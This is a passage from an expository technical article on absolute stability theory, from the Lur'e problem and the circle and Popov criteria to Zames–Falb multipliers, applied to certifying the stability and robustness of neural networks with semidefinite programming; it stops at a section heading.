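# Integral quadratic constraints and absolute stability theory for certifying neural networks

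## The stability problem the method was built to solve

Absolute stability theory is a branch of control theory that studies feedback loops with two parts, one linear and exactly known, the other nonlinear and only roughly known. It provides tests that guarantee the loop comes to rest for any nonlinear part that fits what is known. The tests combine quadratic inequalities that the nonlinear part must satisfy, each with an adjustable weight or filter called a multiplier. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is a more general inequality of this kind that holds for whole signals, summed or integrated over time. Researchers in the Soviet Union, Romania and the United States worked out most of the classical theory between the 1940s and the 1960s.

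A neural network's activations, the scalar functions it applies between matrix multiplications, satisfy the same inequalities. A test that engineers devised for an imperfect actuator can therefore prove, for example, that a small change in a network's input changes its output by at most a stated multiple of that change, or that a machine under the network's control returns to its resting position. The proof is a certificate, a set of numbers whose validity implies the property. Computers search for these numbers using semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation over matrices.

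### The Lur'e problem

In 1868 about 75,000 steam engines in England alone ran under Watt governors, devices that throttle the steam when the engine speeds up. Nobody had a theory for choosing a governor's parameters, and accidents were common, as Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues (2021) recount in *The birth of the global stability theory and the theory of hidden oscillations*. In 1877 the engineer I.A. Vyshnegradsky modeled an engine and its governor, with dry friction as a discontinuous nonlinearity. He then dropped the friction, found the conditions under which the remaining linear model was stable, and conjectured that they were enough for the real machine too. A.A. Andronov and A.G. Maier proved this conjecture in the 1940s.

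A.I. Lur'e and V.N. Postnikov posed the general problem in 1944. In modern notation their system is

ẋ = Ax − Bφ(y), y = Cx,

where x is a vector of state variables (positions, speeds, pressures), A, B and C are known matrices, and φ is a scalar function with φ(0) = 0. As a block diagram this is two boxes in a ring. The first box is linear and has memory: it holds x and sends out y. The second box has no memory. It applies φ to the current value of y, and the result goes back, with its sign flipped, into the first box.

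The unusual feature is that nobody specifies φ. Liberzon, in *Absolute Stability of Dynamical Systems (Survey)*, traces this idea to B.V. Bulgakov, who in 1942 considered equations whose nonlinear characteristic is known only to lie within a given angle. There was a practical reason for it, since the characteristics of real components drift in service in ways that the designer cannot predict. The "angle" is what people now call a sector bound: the graph of φ lies between the horizontal axis and a line of slope k, or in symbols

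0 ≤ yφ(y) ≤ ky².

Often more is known. A function is slope-restricted to [0, k], in the definition that Carrasco, Turner and Heath (2016) use in *Zames–Falb multipliers for absolute stability*, if every chord of its graph has slope between 0 and k:

0 ≤ (φ(x) − φ(y)) / (x − y) ≤ k for all x ≠ y.

Setting y = 0 gives the sector bound, so a slope restriction is the stronger assumption. The converse fails because x·sin²x stays in the sector [0, 1] but has arbitrarily steep positive and negative slopes.

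The two standard activations, ReLU and tanh, are slope-restricted to [0, 1], meaning that every chord of their graphs has a slope between 0 and 1. For ReLU, max(0, x), a chord between two positive points has slope 1, a chord between two negative points has slope 0, and a chord from a negative y to a positive x has slope x/(x − y), which is between 0 and 1. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²x, which lies in (0, 1], and by the mean value theorem every chord's slope equals the derivative at some point. Both functions are zero at zero, so they also lie in the sector [0, 1].

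Stability here means that trajectories starting near x = 0 stay near it and that trajectories from every starting point converge to it. Carrasco and colleagues work with an input–output version, in which disturbances of finite energy must produce only signals of finite energy. The loop is absolutely stable if it is stable for every φ in the stated class. Lur'e's problem is to find conditions on A, B and C that guarantee this.

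### Why testing every linear gain is not enough

The class of functions in the sector [0, k] includes the straight lines φ(y) = hy with h between 0 and k. For a straight line the whole loop is linear, with matrix A − hBC, and its stability can be checked from the eigenvalues. Absolute stability therefore requires every one of these linear loops to be stable. In 1949 M.A. Aizerman, who had heard about the Andronov–Maier result at Andronov's seminar in Moscow, asked whether this condition is also sufficient. Had the answer been yes, absolute stability could be tested by checking eigenvalues as h varies from 0 to k, and little further theory would be needed.

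The answer is no, and a small discrete-time loop is enough to see it:

x(t+1) = 1.8x(t) − 0.9x(t−1) − 3.6φ(x(t)).

With φ(x) = hx, stability depends on the roots of z² − (1.8 − 3.6h)z + 0.9. Both lie inside the unit circle as long as the middle coefficient is smaller than 1.9 in size. For h between 0 and 1 it is at most 1.8, so the loop is stable for every linear gain in the sector. A nonlinear φ in the same sector can still make it unstable. Let g ≈ 2.208 be the positive root of g² = 1.8g + 0.9, and let φ(x) = x wherever |x| is an even power of g and φ(x) = 0 wherever |x| is an odd power of g, with the values in between joined up without leaving the sector. Starting from x(−1) = 1/g and x(0) = 1, the loop produces −2.21, −4.87, 10.76, 23.75, more than doubling in size at every step.

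The nonlinearity φ acts like a gain φ(x)/x whose value depends on x. On this trajectory the gain alternates between 1 and 0. The loop is stable if the gain stays fixed at either value, but a system that alternates between two stable linear systems can be unstable.

Historians disagree about who first refuted Aizerman's conjecture. Kuznetsov and colleagues credit N.N. Krasovsky, who in 1952 gave a second-order example with solutions that go to infinity. Liberzon credits V.A. Pliss for a third-order example from 1956.

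The φ above has to keep dropping back to zero, so its slope is sometimes negative. In 1957 R.E. Kalman proposed a version of the conjecture that excludes such functions by also requiring the slope of φ to stay within the range of stable linear gains. In continuous time this version is true for systems up to third order, and for some years people believed it was true in general. R.E. Fitts published fourth-order counterexamples in 1966. N.E. Barabanov later found mistakes in them and constructed others.

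The linear test can mislead badly for a plant of the type that Fitts studied. Carrasco and colleagues take the transfer function G(s) = s²/(s² + 0.2s + 1)², the ratio of output to input for a signal of complex frequency s. With a linear gain k, the closed loop has its poles where (s² + 0.2s + 1)² + ks² = 0, or equivalently where s² + (0.2 ± i√k)s + 1 = 0. No point s = iω on the imaginary axis solves this equation, because the imaginary part forces ω = 0, and s = 0 is not a root. The poles therefore never cross into the unstable half-plane, however large k becomes. Yet with a saturation (a function that is linear near zero and flat beyond a limit) in series with a gain of 2000, the loop appears unstable in their simulation.

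Recurrent neural networks operate in discrete time, where the Kalman conjecture already fails for second-order systems. Heath, Carrasco and de la Sen showed this in *Second-order counterexamples to the discrete-time Kalman conjecture* by finding stable periodic solutions where the conjecture predicts convergence. *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* (2020) gives a method for constructing a monotone φ that makes the loop cycle forever, provided the linear part meets a certain phase condition.

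### Lyapunov functions and a worked proof

So a proof has to cover every way the effective gain might vary along a trajectory. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, a scalar V(x) that behaves like stored energy. If V is positive everywhere except at x = 0, decreases along every trajectory that is not already at zero, and grows without limit as x does, then every trajectory converges to zero. E.A. Barbashin and Krasovsky added the last condition in 1952, with an example showing that without it trajectories can escape even though V keeps decreasing.

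Lyapunov had shown by about 1890 that a quadratic V is always enough to prove the stability of a stable linear system ẋ = Ax. The system is stable if and only if there is a positive definite matrix P with AᵀP + PA negative definite, and then V = xᵀPx works. *Analysis of Lur'e dominant systems in the frequency domain* (2017) uses this fact to locate the gap in Kalman's conjecture. If the loop is stable for every linear gain K, then each K has its own matrix P_K, but a quadratic Lyapunov function for the nonlinear loop requires a single P that works for every K.

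Here is a complete proof for a loop with one state variable:

x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.8φ(x),

where x⁺ is the next value of x, and φ can be any function with φ(0) = 0 and slopes in [0, 1]. Take V = x². Writing φ for φ(x), the change in V over one step is

(0.5x − 0.8φ)² − x² = −0.75x² − 0.8xφ + 0.64φ².

This needs to be negative, and as it stands it isn't always. At x = 0 and φ = 1 it equals 0.64. But that combination can't occur, because φ(0) = 0, and the algebra has to be told so. The sector bound does it: φ and x − φ never have opposite signs, so 2φ(x − φ) ≥ 0. Add this quantity to the change in V with a weight of 0.5, and the sum is

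−0.75x² + 0.2xφ − 0.36φ².

The corresponding symmetric matrix has rows (−0.75, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.36). Its diagonal entries are negative and its determinant, 0.27 − 0.01 = 0.26, is positive, so it is negative definite. The sum is therefore negative unless x and φ are both zero. The change in V equals that sum minus a nonnegative term, so V falls at every step for every such φ, including ReLU and tanh. The certificate is the pair 1 (the coefficient of x² in V) and 0.5.

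Adding a weighted valid inequality in this way is called the S-procedure. To prove that a quadratic form is negative wherever some other quadratic forms are non-negative, it is enough to find non-negative weights such that the first form plus the weighted sum of the others is negative everywhere. Scholl (2026) describes the geometry in *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability*. A sector is the region where a quadratic form w is non-negative, so if V changes at a rate of at most −w, it cannot increase inside the sector. Scholl points out an advantage of this approach, which is that it still yields a result for a region of starting states when φ obeys the sector bound only near zero.

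With a single inequality, the S-procedure is exact, provided that some point satisfies the inequality strictly. If no weight works, then the first form fails somewhere in the sector. With several inequalities, the procedure is only sufficient, as Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994) explain in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*. A large network introduces many inequalities, which is one source of conservatism, the gap between what a test can prove and what is true.

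A suitable weight, such as 0.5, can be found by treating the weight as an unknown λ. The matrix then has rows (−0.75, λ − 0.4) and (λ − 0.4, 0.64 − 2λ), whose entries are affine in λ. Requiring such a matrix to be negative (or positive) definite gives a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. The solutions of an LMI always form a convex set, which in this case is the interval from about 0.324 to 1.976.

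A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear cost subject to LMIs. An SDP can find how fast the loop settles by finding the smallest r such that x² shrinks to at most r times its value at each step. The top-left entry of the matrix becomes 0.25 − r, and the program minimises r over r and λ, now requiring only that the matrix have no positive eigenvalue. The solution is λ = 0.4 and r = 0.25, so |x| at least halves at each step. This bound is exact because φ = 0 attains it. The original weight, λ = 0.5, also proves stability but gives a slightly worse factor of 0.527 per step.

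### The circle and Popov criteria

Researchers around 1960 had no SDP solvers. They had frequency responses, which an engineer could measure and plot, and they looked for conditions that one could read off the plot. Write G(iω) for the response of the linear box to a sinusoid of frequency ω, and assume that the linear box is stable by itself. The circle criterion for a sector [0, k] is

Re G(iω) + 1/k ≥ δ for some δ > 0 and all ω.

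The plot of G(iω) in the complex plane must stay to the right of the vertical line through −1/k. For a sector with two positive slopes, the line becomes a circle, which is why the test is called the circle criterion. It assumes nothing about φ except the sector bound, so φ may change with time.

V.M. Popov's criterion adds the assumption that φ does not change with time, and gets more freedom in return. It is enough that for some η ≥ 0

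Re[(1 + iωη)G(iω)] + 1/k > 0 for all ω.

The factor 1 + iωη is a multiplier, and setting η = 0 gives essentially the circle criterion. Popov presented the result in 1960 at the first world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control. According to Kuznetsov and colleagues, Aizerman doubted the result and asked a young postdoc, E.N. Rosenwasser, to find the gap in the proof. Rosenwasser found that the proof was correct, and two years later he derived the circle criterion by a related argument.

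Both criteria consist of infinitely many inequalities, one per frequency, and neither involves a Lyapunov function. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov (KYP) lemma connects these inequalities to Lyapunov functions. V.A. Yakubovich published a first version in 1962, and a stronger one is the "main lemma" of Kalman's *Lyapunov Functions for the Problem of Lur'e in Automatic Control*. Under some technical conditions, the lemma implies that the non-strict circle criterion, Re G(iω) + 1/k ≥ 0 at every frequency, holds if and only if there is a positive definite P for which the block matrix with rows (AᵀP + PA, PB − Cᵀ) and (BᵀP − C, −2/k) has no positive eigenvalue.

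That matrix again comes from the S-procedure. Differentiating V = xᵀPx along the loop, adding the sector inequality 2φ(y)(y − φ(y)/k) ≥ 0, and collecting terms in x and −φ gives the same blocks. One direction of the lemma is easy to prove, because substituting the state's response to a sinusoid into the matrix inequality gives the frequency condition. For the other direction, Kalman constructs P explicitly by factoring a polynomial that the frequency condition guarantees is non-negative.

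The two sides agree on the scalar example. Its linear part is G(z) = 0.8/(z − 0.5), evaluated on the unit circle because the system is in discrete time, where z replaces iω. The real part of G is lowest at z = −1, where it equals −0.533. Adding 1/k with k = 1 leaves a margin of 0.467. The criterion allows any k below 1.875, which is also the point at which linear gains start to destabilise the loop, so the criterion is not conservative for this system.

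Kalman used the lemma to settle Lur'e's original question for loops that contain an integrator and have no upper limit on the sector. Lur'e and Postnikov had looked for a Lyapunov function V that is a quadratic plus a multiple of the integral of φ. Such a V exists exactly when a frequency condition of Popov's type holds. For a while many thought the problem was practically solved, and Aizerman wrote that everyone in the field was sure the necessary and sufficient conditions lay "somewhere very close". Then in 1967 Yakubovich constructed an absolutely stable system that fails Popov's test, which showed that passing the test is not necessary for absolute stability.

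For the fourth-order plant with the saturation, the lowest value of Re G(iω) is −3.125, so the circle criterion proves stability only for k below 0.32. The free parameter η in the Popov criterion doesn't raise this limit, because any η > 0 makes the condition harder to satisfy near ω = 0.84. The loop is stable for every linear gain, but with the saturation it is unstable in simulation at k = 2000. Between 0.32 and 2000, neither criterion can determine whether the loop is stable. Neither uses the slope restriction. Zames–Falb multipliers, a larger family that does, came out of work on this plant.

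### From hand calculation to networks

Lur'e and his contemporaries solved their matrix inequalities by hand, which limited them to systems of second or third order. The graphical criteria of the 1960s worked for higher-order systems but, as Boyd and colleagues remark, did not extend usefully to systems with more than one nonlinearity. In 1971 J.C. Willems asked whether the matrix inequality itself "can be exploited in computational algorithms". E.S. Pyatnitskii and V.I. Skorodinskii did so in 1982 by turning Lur'e's problem with several nonlinearities into a convex optimisation problem and solving it numerically. From 1988 Yurii Nesterov and Arkadii Nemirovskii developed interior-point methods for linear matrix inequalities, which made the computation fast in practice as well as polynomial-time in theory.

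Certifying a neural network means handling several nonlinearities at once. A network multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector, applies ReLU or tanh to each entry of the result, and repeats. If we group all the activations into a single block, everything outside it is linear apart from the added constants. The block contains hundreds or thousands of copies of one function with slopes in [0, 1].

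## Zames–Falb multipliers and where they came from

The slope restriction relates the values of φ at two different points, so it can also relate φ's inputs and outputs at two different times. Zames–Falb multipliers use this by combining a signal with delayed and advanced copies of itself. Each multiplier is a filter that gives an inequality that holds for every φ with slopes in [0, k]. Finding one multiplier that suits the loop's linear part is enough to prove the loop stable.

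### O'Shea's idea and its neglect

R.P. O'Shea proposed these multipliers in 1966. His first paper allowed only causal filters, whose output depends on the present and past of the input. In 1967 he also allowed non-causal filters, which use future values. That same year, he and M. Younis treated discrete time. The mathematics in O'Shea's papers was flawed, and after several published comments on them, G. Zames and P.L. Falb gave the first correct proof in 1968. According to the tutorial by Carrasco and colleagues, everyone involved acknowledged at the time that the idea was O'Shea's.

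Willems and Brockett (1968) found a simple foundation for the discrete-time case in *Some New Rearrangement Inequalities Having Application in Stability Analysis*. They noticed that O'Shea's result closely resembled formulas that other engineers had derived for the power at different frequencies in nonlinear circuits. Some of those engineers had used an inequality about reordered sequences from a classic book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, and the same inequality also gives the stability result.

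The multipliers then attracted little interest for about twenty years. The circle criterion can be checked with one plot, but choosing the best of infinitely many filters requires numerical optimisation. M.G. Safonov and G. Wyetzner proposed the first computer search in 1987, in *Computer-aided stability analysis renders Popov criterion obsolete*. Ten years later, A. Megretski and A. Rantzer revived interest in the multipliers by using them as an example in their paper on integral quadratic constraints.

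The name "Zames–Falb multiplier" seems to come from papers that X. Chen and J. Wen published in 1995 and 1996. As it spread, people stopped citing O'Shea. Some authors now write "O'Shea–Zames–Falb" to correct this, on the grounds that he introduced both the family of filters and the idea of letting them be non-causal. Turner, in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, is a little more reserved, saying that O'Shea "did not quite work out the precise mathematics" but deserves credit for the original idea. Carrasco and colleagues think the field also largely forgot O'Shea's method for choosing a multiplier by its phase.

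### The rearrangement inequality

Let φ be monotone, meaning that it never decreases, with φ(0) = 0, and let v(t) be a signal with finite energy, where t runs over all the integers. Then for every shift j, positive or negative,

Σ φ(v(t)) v(t) ≥ Σ φ(v(t)) v(t−j),

where both sums run over t.

Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya explained the inequality with a lever. Suppose there are hooks at various distances from the pivot, and a set of weights to hang on them. The turning force is greatest if the heaviest weight hangs on the farthest hook, the next heaviest on the next farthest, and so on. Here the values v(t) are the distances and the values φ(v(t)) are the weights. Since φ is monotone, the largest weight already hangs on the farthest hook. Shifting v only changes which weight goes with which distance, so it cannot increase the sum. (For a signal of finite length, add enough zeros at each end,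 and the shift becomes a reordering.)

Turner's proof uses convexity instead. Let F(x) be the integral of φ from 0 to x. Its slope is φ, which never decreases, so F is convex and its graph lies above all its tangents. Comparing the tangent at v(t) with the value of F at v(t−j) gives

φ(v(t)) (v(t) − v(t−j)) ≥ F(v(t)) − F(v(t−j)).

Now sum over t. The right-hand side adds up to zero, because both of its terms run through the same values.

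As a check, take v = (2, −1, 3), with zeros before and after, and let φ be ReLU, so that φ(v) = (2, 0, 3). The unshifted sum is 4 + 0 + 9 = 13. Delaying v by one step gives 3·(−1) = −3, and delaying it by two gives 3·2 = 6. Advancing it by one step gives 2·(−1) = −2, and advancing it by two gives 2·3 = 6. Longer shifts give 0, so no shift gives a sum greater than 13.

### From shifts to a filter

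Choose a weight h_j ≥ 0 for each non-zero shift j, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Multiply each shift inequality by its weight and add them all up. Since the unshifted sum is never negative, the result is

Σ φ(v(t)) [v(t) − Σ h_j v(t−j)] ≥ 0,

where the inner sum runs over j. The square bracket is the output of the filter M(z) = 1 − H(z), with H(z) = Σ h_j z⁻ʲ, and z⁻¹ stands for a delay of one step. This M is a Zames–Falb multiplier. In the example, a weight of 0.4 on the one-step delay and 0.5 on the two-step advance gives 13 − 0.4·(−3) − 0.5·6 = 11.2.

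Both conditions on the weights are necessary. Suppose the weights add up to more than 1, and let φ(x) = x and v = 1 for a very long time. Each shifted sum is then almost as large as the unshifted one, so their weighted total exceeds it. Negative weights fail for ReLU. With v = (1, −c), the unshifted sum is 1, and the sum with v advanced by one step is −c. A weight of −0.1 on that advance makes the total 1 − 0.1c, which is negative once c exceeds 10.

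Willems and Brockett proved a more general result. The sum of m(t, r)φ(v(t))v(r) over all pairs of times t and r is non-negative for every monotone φ and every signal v exactly when the matrix of coefficients m(t, r) is doubly hyperdominant, meaning that its off-diagonal entries are at most zero and its rows and columns all have non-negative sums. For finite matrices, the proof adds a row and a column so that every row and column sums to zero, then writes the enlarged matrix as a positive combination of matrices I − P, where each P is a permutation matrix. The lever argument shows that the sum is non-negative for each I − P. A multiplier is the case in which m(t, r) depends only on t − r. The indices can also label the neurons in a layer instead of times, so the theorem applies to repeated nonlinearities.

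More multipliers are available if φ is odd (φ(−x) = −φ(x)). Then F is even, and the tangent argument also works with −v(t−j) in place of v(t−j), so the absolute value of each shifted sum is at most the unshifted sum. The weights may now have either sign, as long as their absolute values add up to at most 1. Since tanh is odd and ReLU isn't, a tanh network has a larger choice of multipliers.

*Multipliers for nonlinearities with monotone bounds* (Heath, Carrasco and Altshuller, 2020) covers the cases in between. If a monotone φ lies between some odd monotone function and B times that function, negative weights are allowed but count B times as much towards the limit of 1. For example, a leaky ReLU with slope 1 for positive inputs and 0.1 for negative ones has B = 10.

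### From monotone to slope-restricted functions

So far nothing has used the upper bound k on the slope. To bring it in, replace v by

u = v − φ(v)/k.

This is a loop transformation: it moves a term 1/k from the nonlinear box to the linear one without changing the loop as a whole. When v rises by some amount d, φ(v) rises by between 0 and kd, so u rises by between 0 and d. Therefore u and φ(v) are in the same order, and the previous inequality holds with u in place of v:

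Σ φ(v(t)) (Mu)(t) ≥ 0.

For ReLU with k = 1, u is zero for every positive v, so φ(v) is no longer a function of u. The lever argument still works because it only requires the two sequences to be in the same order. With v = (2, −1, 3), u is (0, −1, 0). The unshifted sum is now 0, while the shifted sums are −3, −2 or 0.

Next, close the loop. With no outside input, v = −Gφ(v), where G is the linear part, so u = −(G + 1/k)φ(v) and the inequality becomes

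Σ φ(v(t)) [M(G + 1/k)φ(v)](t) ≤ 0.

In terms of frequencies, the left side is an average of Re[M(z)(G(z) + 1/k)] over the unit circle, weighted by the energy of φ(v) at each frequency. If that real part is always positive, the only way to satisfy the inequality is for φ(v) to be zero at all times. Multiplying by k gives the usual form of the stability condition:

Re{M(z)(1 + kG(z))} > 0 for all |z| = 1.

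If this condition holds, G is stable by itself, and the absolute values of the weights sum to less than 1, then the loop is stable for every φ with slopes in [0, k]. If any weight is negative, φ must also be odd. In continuous time, a function h(t) replaces the weights, and the integral of |h(t)| must be less than 1. Setting M = 1 recovers the circle criterion.

The loop x(t+1) = 1.8x(t) − 0.9x(t−1) − 3.6φ(x(t)), which diverged for a suitable φ in the sector [0, 1], shows how much one delay in the multiplier can help. Its linear part is G(z) = 3.6z/(z² − 1.8z + 0.9). When the slope of φ lies between 0 and k, the circle criterion proves stability only for k up to about 0.02, while the multiplier M(z) = 1 − 0.99z⁻¹ proves it for k up to about 0.19. No multiplier can prove stability for k = 7/12, or about 0.58, because an odd φ with φ(1) = 4/9 and φ(2) = 37/36 can satisfy that slope bound and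 make the loop repeat 1, 2, −1, −2 forever.

The same inequality is also an integral quadratic constraint. It uses a quadratic form in the Fourier transforms of v and φ(v), whose matrix has rows (0, kM*) and (kM, −M − M*), where the star denotes the complex conjugate. Turner derives the continuous-time result in this form, which makes it easy to combine with other constraints.

### Why a multiplier may use the future

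The argument above assumed that φ(v) has finite energy, which is part of what a stability proof has to show. For a causal M, the passivity theorem removes the need for this assumption. A passive block can absorb energy but never supply more than it has stored. By the theorem, a feedback loop of two causal passive blocks is stable if the linear one is strictly passive. The proof splits the loop into two such blocks, with M in one and its inverse in the other.

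This doesn't work directly if M uses future values. Nobody has to build M, which exists only in the proof, but the passivity theorem does need causal blocks. Zames and Falb solved the problem by writing M as a product M_a·M_c, where M_c and its inverse use only the past and M_a and its inverse use only the future. For example,

1 − 0.4z − 0.4z⁻¹ = 0.8(1 − 0.5z)(1 − 0.5z⁻¹).

In the sum of φ(v) times Mu, the factor M_a can be moved from u to φ(v) by reversing it in time. The reversed factor is causal, so both blocks contain only causal filters and the passivity theorem applies. The limit on the weights guarantees that such a factorisation exists. Megretski and Rantzer's theorem avoids factorisation by scaling the nonlinearity up gradually from zero, but Carrasco and colleagues point out that this approach is no more general for Zames–Falb multipliers.

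O'Shea wanted non-causal filters because they give more freedom over phase. M(1 + kG) has a positive real part when its phase is between −90° and 90°, so M has to correct the phase of 1 + kG wherever it leaves that range. A causal first-order multiplier can raise the phase by nearly 90° but can lower it by only about 19°. These limits are reversed for a first-order multiplier that uses only future values of its input.

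His example was G(s) = s²/(s² + 2ζs + 1)², where ζ is the damping. With ζ = 0.1 this is the plant that became unstable in simulation with a saturation. With ζ = 0.6, the circle criterion proves stability for k up to 11.52. Beyond that, the phase of 1 + kG is too high at some frequencies below ω = 1 and too low at some above it. Popov's factor 1 + ηs again doesn't help, since it moves the phase in the same direction at every frequency. O'Shea used

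M(s) = (s + 1)(p − s)/(1 − s)

with a small positive p. Apart from very low frequencies, its phase is negative below ω = 1 and positive above it, as required. The price is a pole in the right half-plane, which makes the filter non-causal. With p small enough, this multiplier proves stability for every k, and O'Shea's analysis does the same for every damping ratio above 0.5.

### Multipliers with the same phase

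O'Shea's M is not strictly a Zames–Falb multiplier, because it grows without limit at high frequency. But whether the real part is positive depends only on phase, so any Zames–Falb multiplier that corrects the phase equally well can replace it.

Carrasco, Heath and Lanzon, in *Equivalence between classes of multipliers for slope-restricted nonlinearities*, turned this idea into a definition. One class is phase-contained in another if, whenever a multiplier from the first proves a loop stable, some multiplier from the second does too. If this holds both ways, the classes are phase-equivalent. For example, the causal filter (s + 3)/(s + 1) = 1 + 2/(s + 1) is outside the Zames–Falb class because the integral of its |h(t)| is 2. The non-causal filter (s − 1)/(s − 3) has the same phase at every frequency, but its integral is 2/3, so it is inside the class and can replace the causal one.

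They showed that several other families from the literature, including Popov's, are phase-contained in the Zames–Falb class when φ is slope-restricted. A new family may therefore contain unfamiliar filters without proving stability for any more loops. This containment depends on the slope bound. For functions that are only monotone, Carrasco, Heath and Lanzon cite an example that needs an added Popov term. In discrete time, by Willems and Brockett's theorem, no time-invariant filter outside the Zames–Falb class gives an inequality that holds for all monotone functions. The theorem does not settle whether a loop with no suitable multiplier must be unstable for some φ, but Carrasco and colleagues conjectured in their tutorial that it must.

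### Searching for a multiplier

A search usually fixes k, looks for a suitable M, then raises k if it finds one and lowers k if it doesn't. Finding M is difficult because the weights limit its response in time and the stability condition limits its response in frequency. There are three main ways to handle both limits in continuous time.

- Safonov and Wyetzner built M out of pure delays and advances. The limit on the weights is then a simple sum, but the program has to sweep over frequencies to check the stability condition, and this can be unreliable.
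- Chen and Wen used a rational M with fixed poles, so that the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma turns the frequency condition into a linear matrix inequality. The computation becomes ill-conditioned if there are many terms.
- Turner, Kerr and Postlethwaite, in *On the existence of stable, causal multipliers for systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*, let the program choose the poles of a causal M of the same order as G. This search uses an upper bound on the integral of |h(t)|, which can be very loose, and works only for odd φ.

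The 2016 tutorial compared later versions of these searches on O'Shea's plant. The table gives the largest k for which each method proved stability.

| Method | ζ = 0.6 | ζ = 0.4 | ζ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle criterion | 11.52 | 5.12 | 2.00 |
| Same order as G, causal, with a Popov term | 23.62 | 10.79 | 4.53 |
| Fixed poles, 18th order | 45.06 | 21.96 | 6.73 |
| Delays and advances | 399.61 | 5.12 | 2.00 |

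The search over delays and advances does best at ζ = 0.6, but it does no better than the circle criterion in the other two columns. At ζ = 0.6, none of the searches matches the multiplier O'Shea found by hand, which works for every k.

*Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers* (Carrasco, Heath and colleagues, 2018) showed that discrete time is easier. It used finite impulse response (FIR) multipliers, which have weights only for shifts of up to n steps each way, so the conditions on the weights are a finite list of linear inequalities. The lemma needs a causal system, and advances would make the system non-causal, but each advance can be replaced by a delay because zʲ and z⁻ʲ have the same real part on the unit circle. For a fixed k, the search is one linear matrix inequality whose unknowns are the weights and a symmetric matrix.

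In principle, we lose nothing by searching only over finite filters. Suppose some multiplier with infinitely many weights satisfies the stability condition with a margin δ. Its weights have a finite sum, so we can drop a tail too small to change the real part by more than δ/2. The shortened filter still obeys the limit on the weights and proves stability, but the required n may be large.

One example in the paper is G(z) = 0.1z/(z² − 1.8z + 0.81), which has the same form as the loop above but more damping. The circle criterion proves stability for slopes up to 0.79. An FIR multiplier with a single shift each way raises this limit to 12.996. The best result for general φ is 13.03, with n = 6, and the best for odd φ is 13.53, with n = 28. At n = 100 the limit for odd φ falls to 13.51 because numerical errors grow with the size of the matrices. With a linear gain, the loop stays stable up to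 36.1. Two recent Lyapunov-based tests gave nearly the same results as very short FIR multipliers, and the paper identifies them as special cases with n = 1 and n = 2.

Whether φ is odd matters much more for another plant, G(z) = (2z + 0.92)/(z² − 0.5z). The circle criterion gives 0.651, and the best multiplier for general φ gives 0.9115. For odd φ the search reaches 1.0869, just below the linear limit of 1.0870. Earlier work had used this plant to show that an asymmetric φ can destabilise a loop that is stable for odd φ, so part of the gap between 0.9115 and 1.0869 reflects a real difference in stability rather than a weakness of the test.

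## Setting up the test for a network

To apply these inequalities to a network, we separate the activations from everything else, write the property we want as a quadratic inequality, and search for weights that make the activations' inequality imply it. Let M stand for whatever matrix describes the activations, so that every input v and output w = φ(v) satisfy

(v, w)ᵀM(v, w) ≥ 0.

For one activation with slopes in [0, 1], the simplest M has rows (0, λ) and (λ, −2λ) with λ ≥ 0. This M gives 2λw(v − w) ≥ 0, the sector inequality from the scalar example. The small examples below use it, but the procedure is the same for any other M.

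### Pulling out the activations

The general form has a state x, an outside input d and an output of interest e. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, write the linear part as

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + B₁w(k) + B₂d(k)
v(k) = C₁x(k) + D₁₁w(k) + D₁₂d(k)
e(k) = C₂x(k) + D₂₁w(k) + D₂₂d(k),

and close the loop with w(k) = φ(v(k)), where φ acts on each entry of v separately.

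A feedforward network with two hidden layers, f(d) = W₃φ(W₂φ(W₁d + b₁) + b₂) + b₃, has no state. The vector v = (v₁, v₂) stacks the inputs of both layers, and w = (w₁, w₂) stacks their outputs. Then v₁ = W₁d + b₁ and v₂ = W₂w₁ + b₂, so D₁₁ contains W₂ in its lower-left block and zeros elsewhere. The output is W₃w₂ + b₃, so D₂₁ = (0, W₃). The table compares this network with a recurrent network, whose state is its last activation output, and an implicit (or equilibrium) network, which defines w as the solution of an equation.

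| Network | Equation | State matrices | D₁₁ | D₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | v₁ = W₁d + b₁, v₂ = W₂w₁ + b₂ | none | rows (0, 0) and (W₂, 0) | W₁ above 0 |
| Recurrent | x(k+1) = φ(Wx(k) + Ud(k) + b) | A = 0, B₁ = I, C₁ = W | 0 | U |
| Implicit | w = φ(Ww + Ud + b) | none | W | U |

If the network controls a machine, x also contains the machine's state, and v depends on the machine's measurements. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) absorbs a final linear layer of the network into the machine's matrices, so the network's output is the output of its last layer of activations.

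### When v depends on w at the same instant

If D₁₁ is not zero, v appears on both sides of its own equation:

v = D₁₁φ(v) + c,

where c collects the terms from the state, the input and the biases. The loop is well-posed if this equation has exactly one solution for every c. A feedforward network always passes, because we can solve for the first layer, then the second, and so on. This is the ordinary forward pass.

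The equation that defines an implicit network can have more than one solution, or none. With a single ReLU and W = 2, for example, the equation is w = max(0, 2w + c), which has two solutions (w = 0 and w = 1) when c = −1 and no solution when c = 1.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) gives a test for activations whose slopes are at most 1 in size. Let |W| denote W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The network is well-posed if the largest eigenvalue of |W|, called the Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue, is below 1. Each application of w ← φ(Ww + c) to two guesses for w multiplies the entrywise absolute difference between them by at most |W|. The powers of |W| shrink to zero when the eigenvalue is below 1, so the iteration converges to the same point from any guess.

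A simpler test is whether the absolute values in each row of W sum to less than 1. This condition is convex, so a training algorithm can enforce it after every update. But it is stricter than the eigenvalue test. For example, a feedforward network always has a Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue of 0, but its row sums can be arbitrarily large. The eigenvalue test is also stricter than necessary. For W = −2, the Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue is 2, but w = max(0, −2w + c) always has exactly one solution, which is 0 for c ≤ 0 and c/3 otherwise.

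The stability and gain proofs below take the existence of trajectories for granted, so well-posedness needs its own check.

### Writing the property as an inequality

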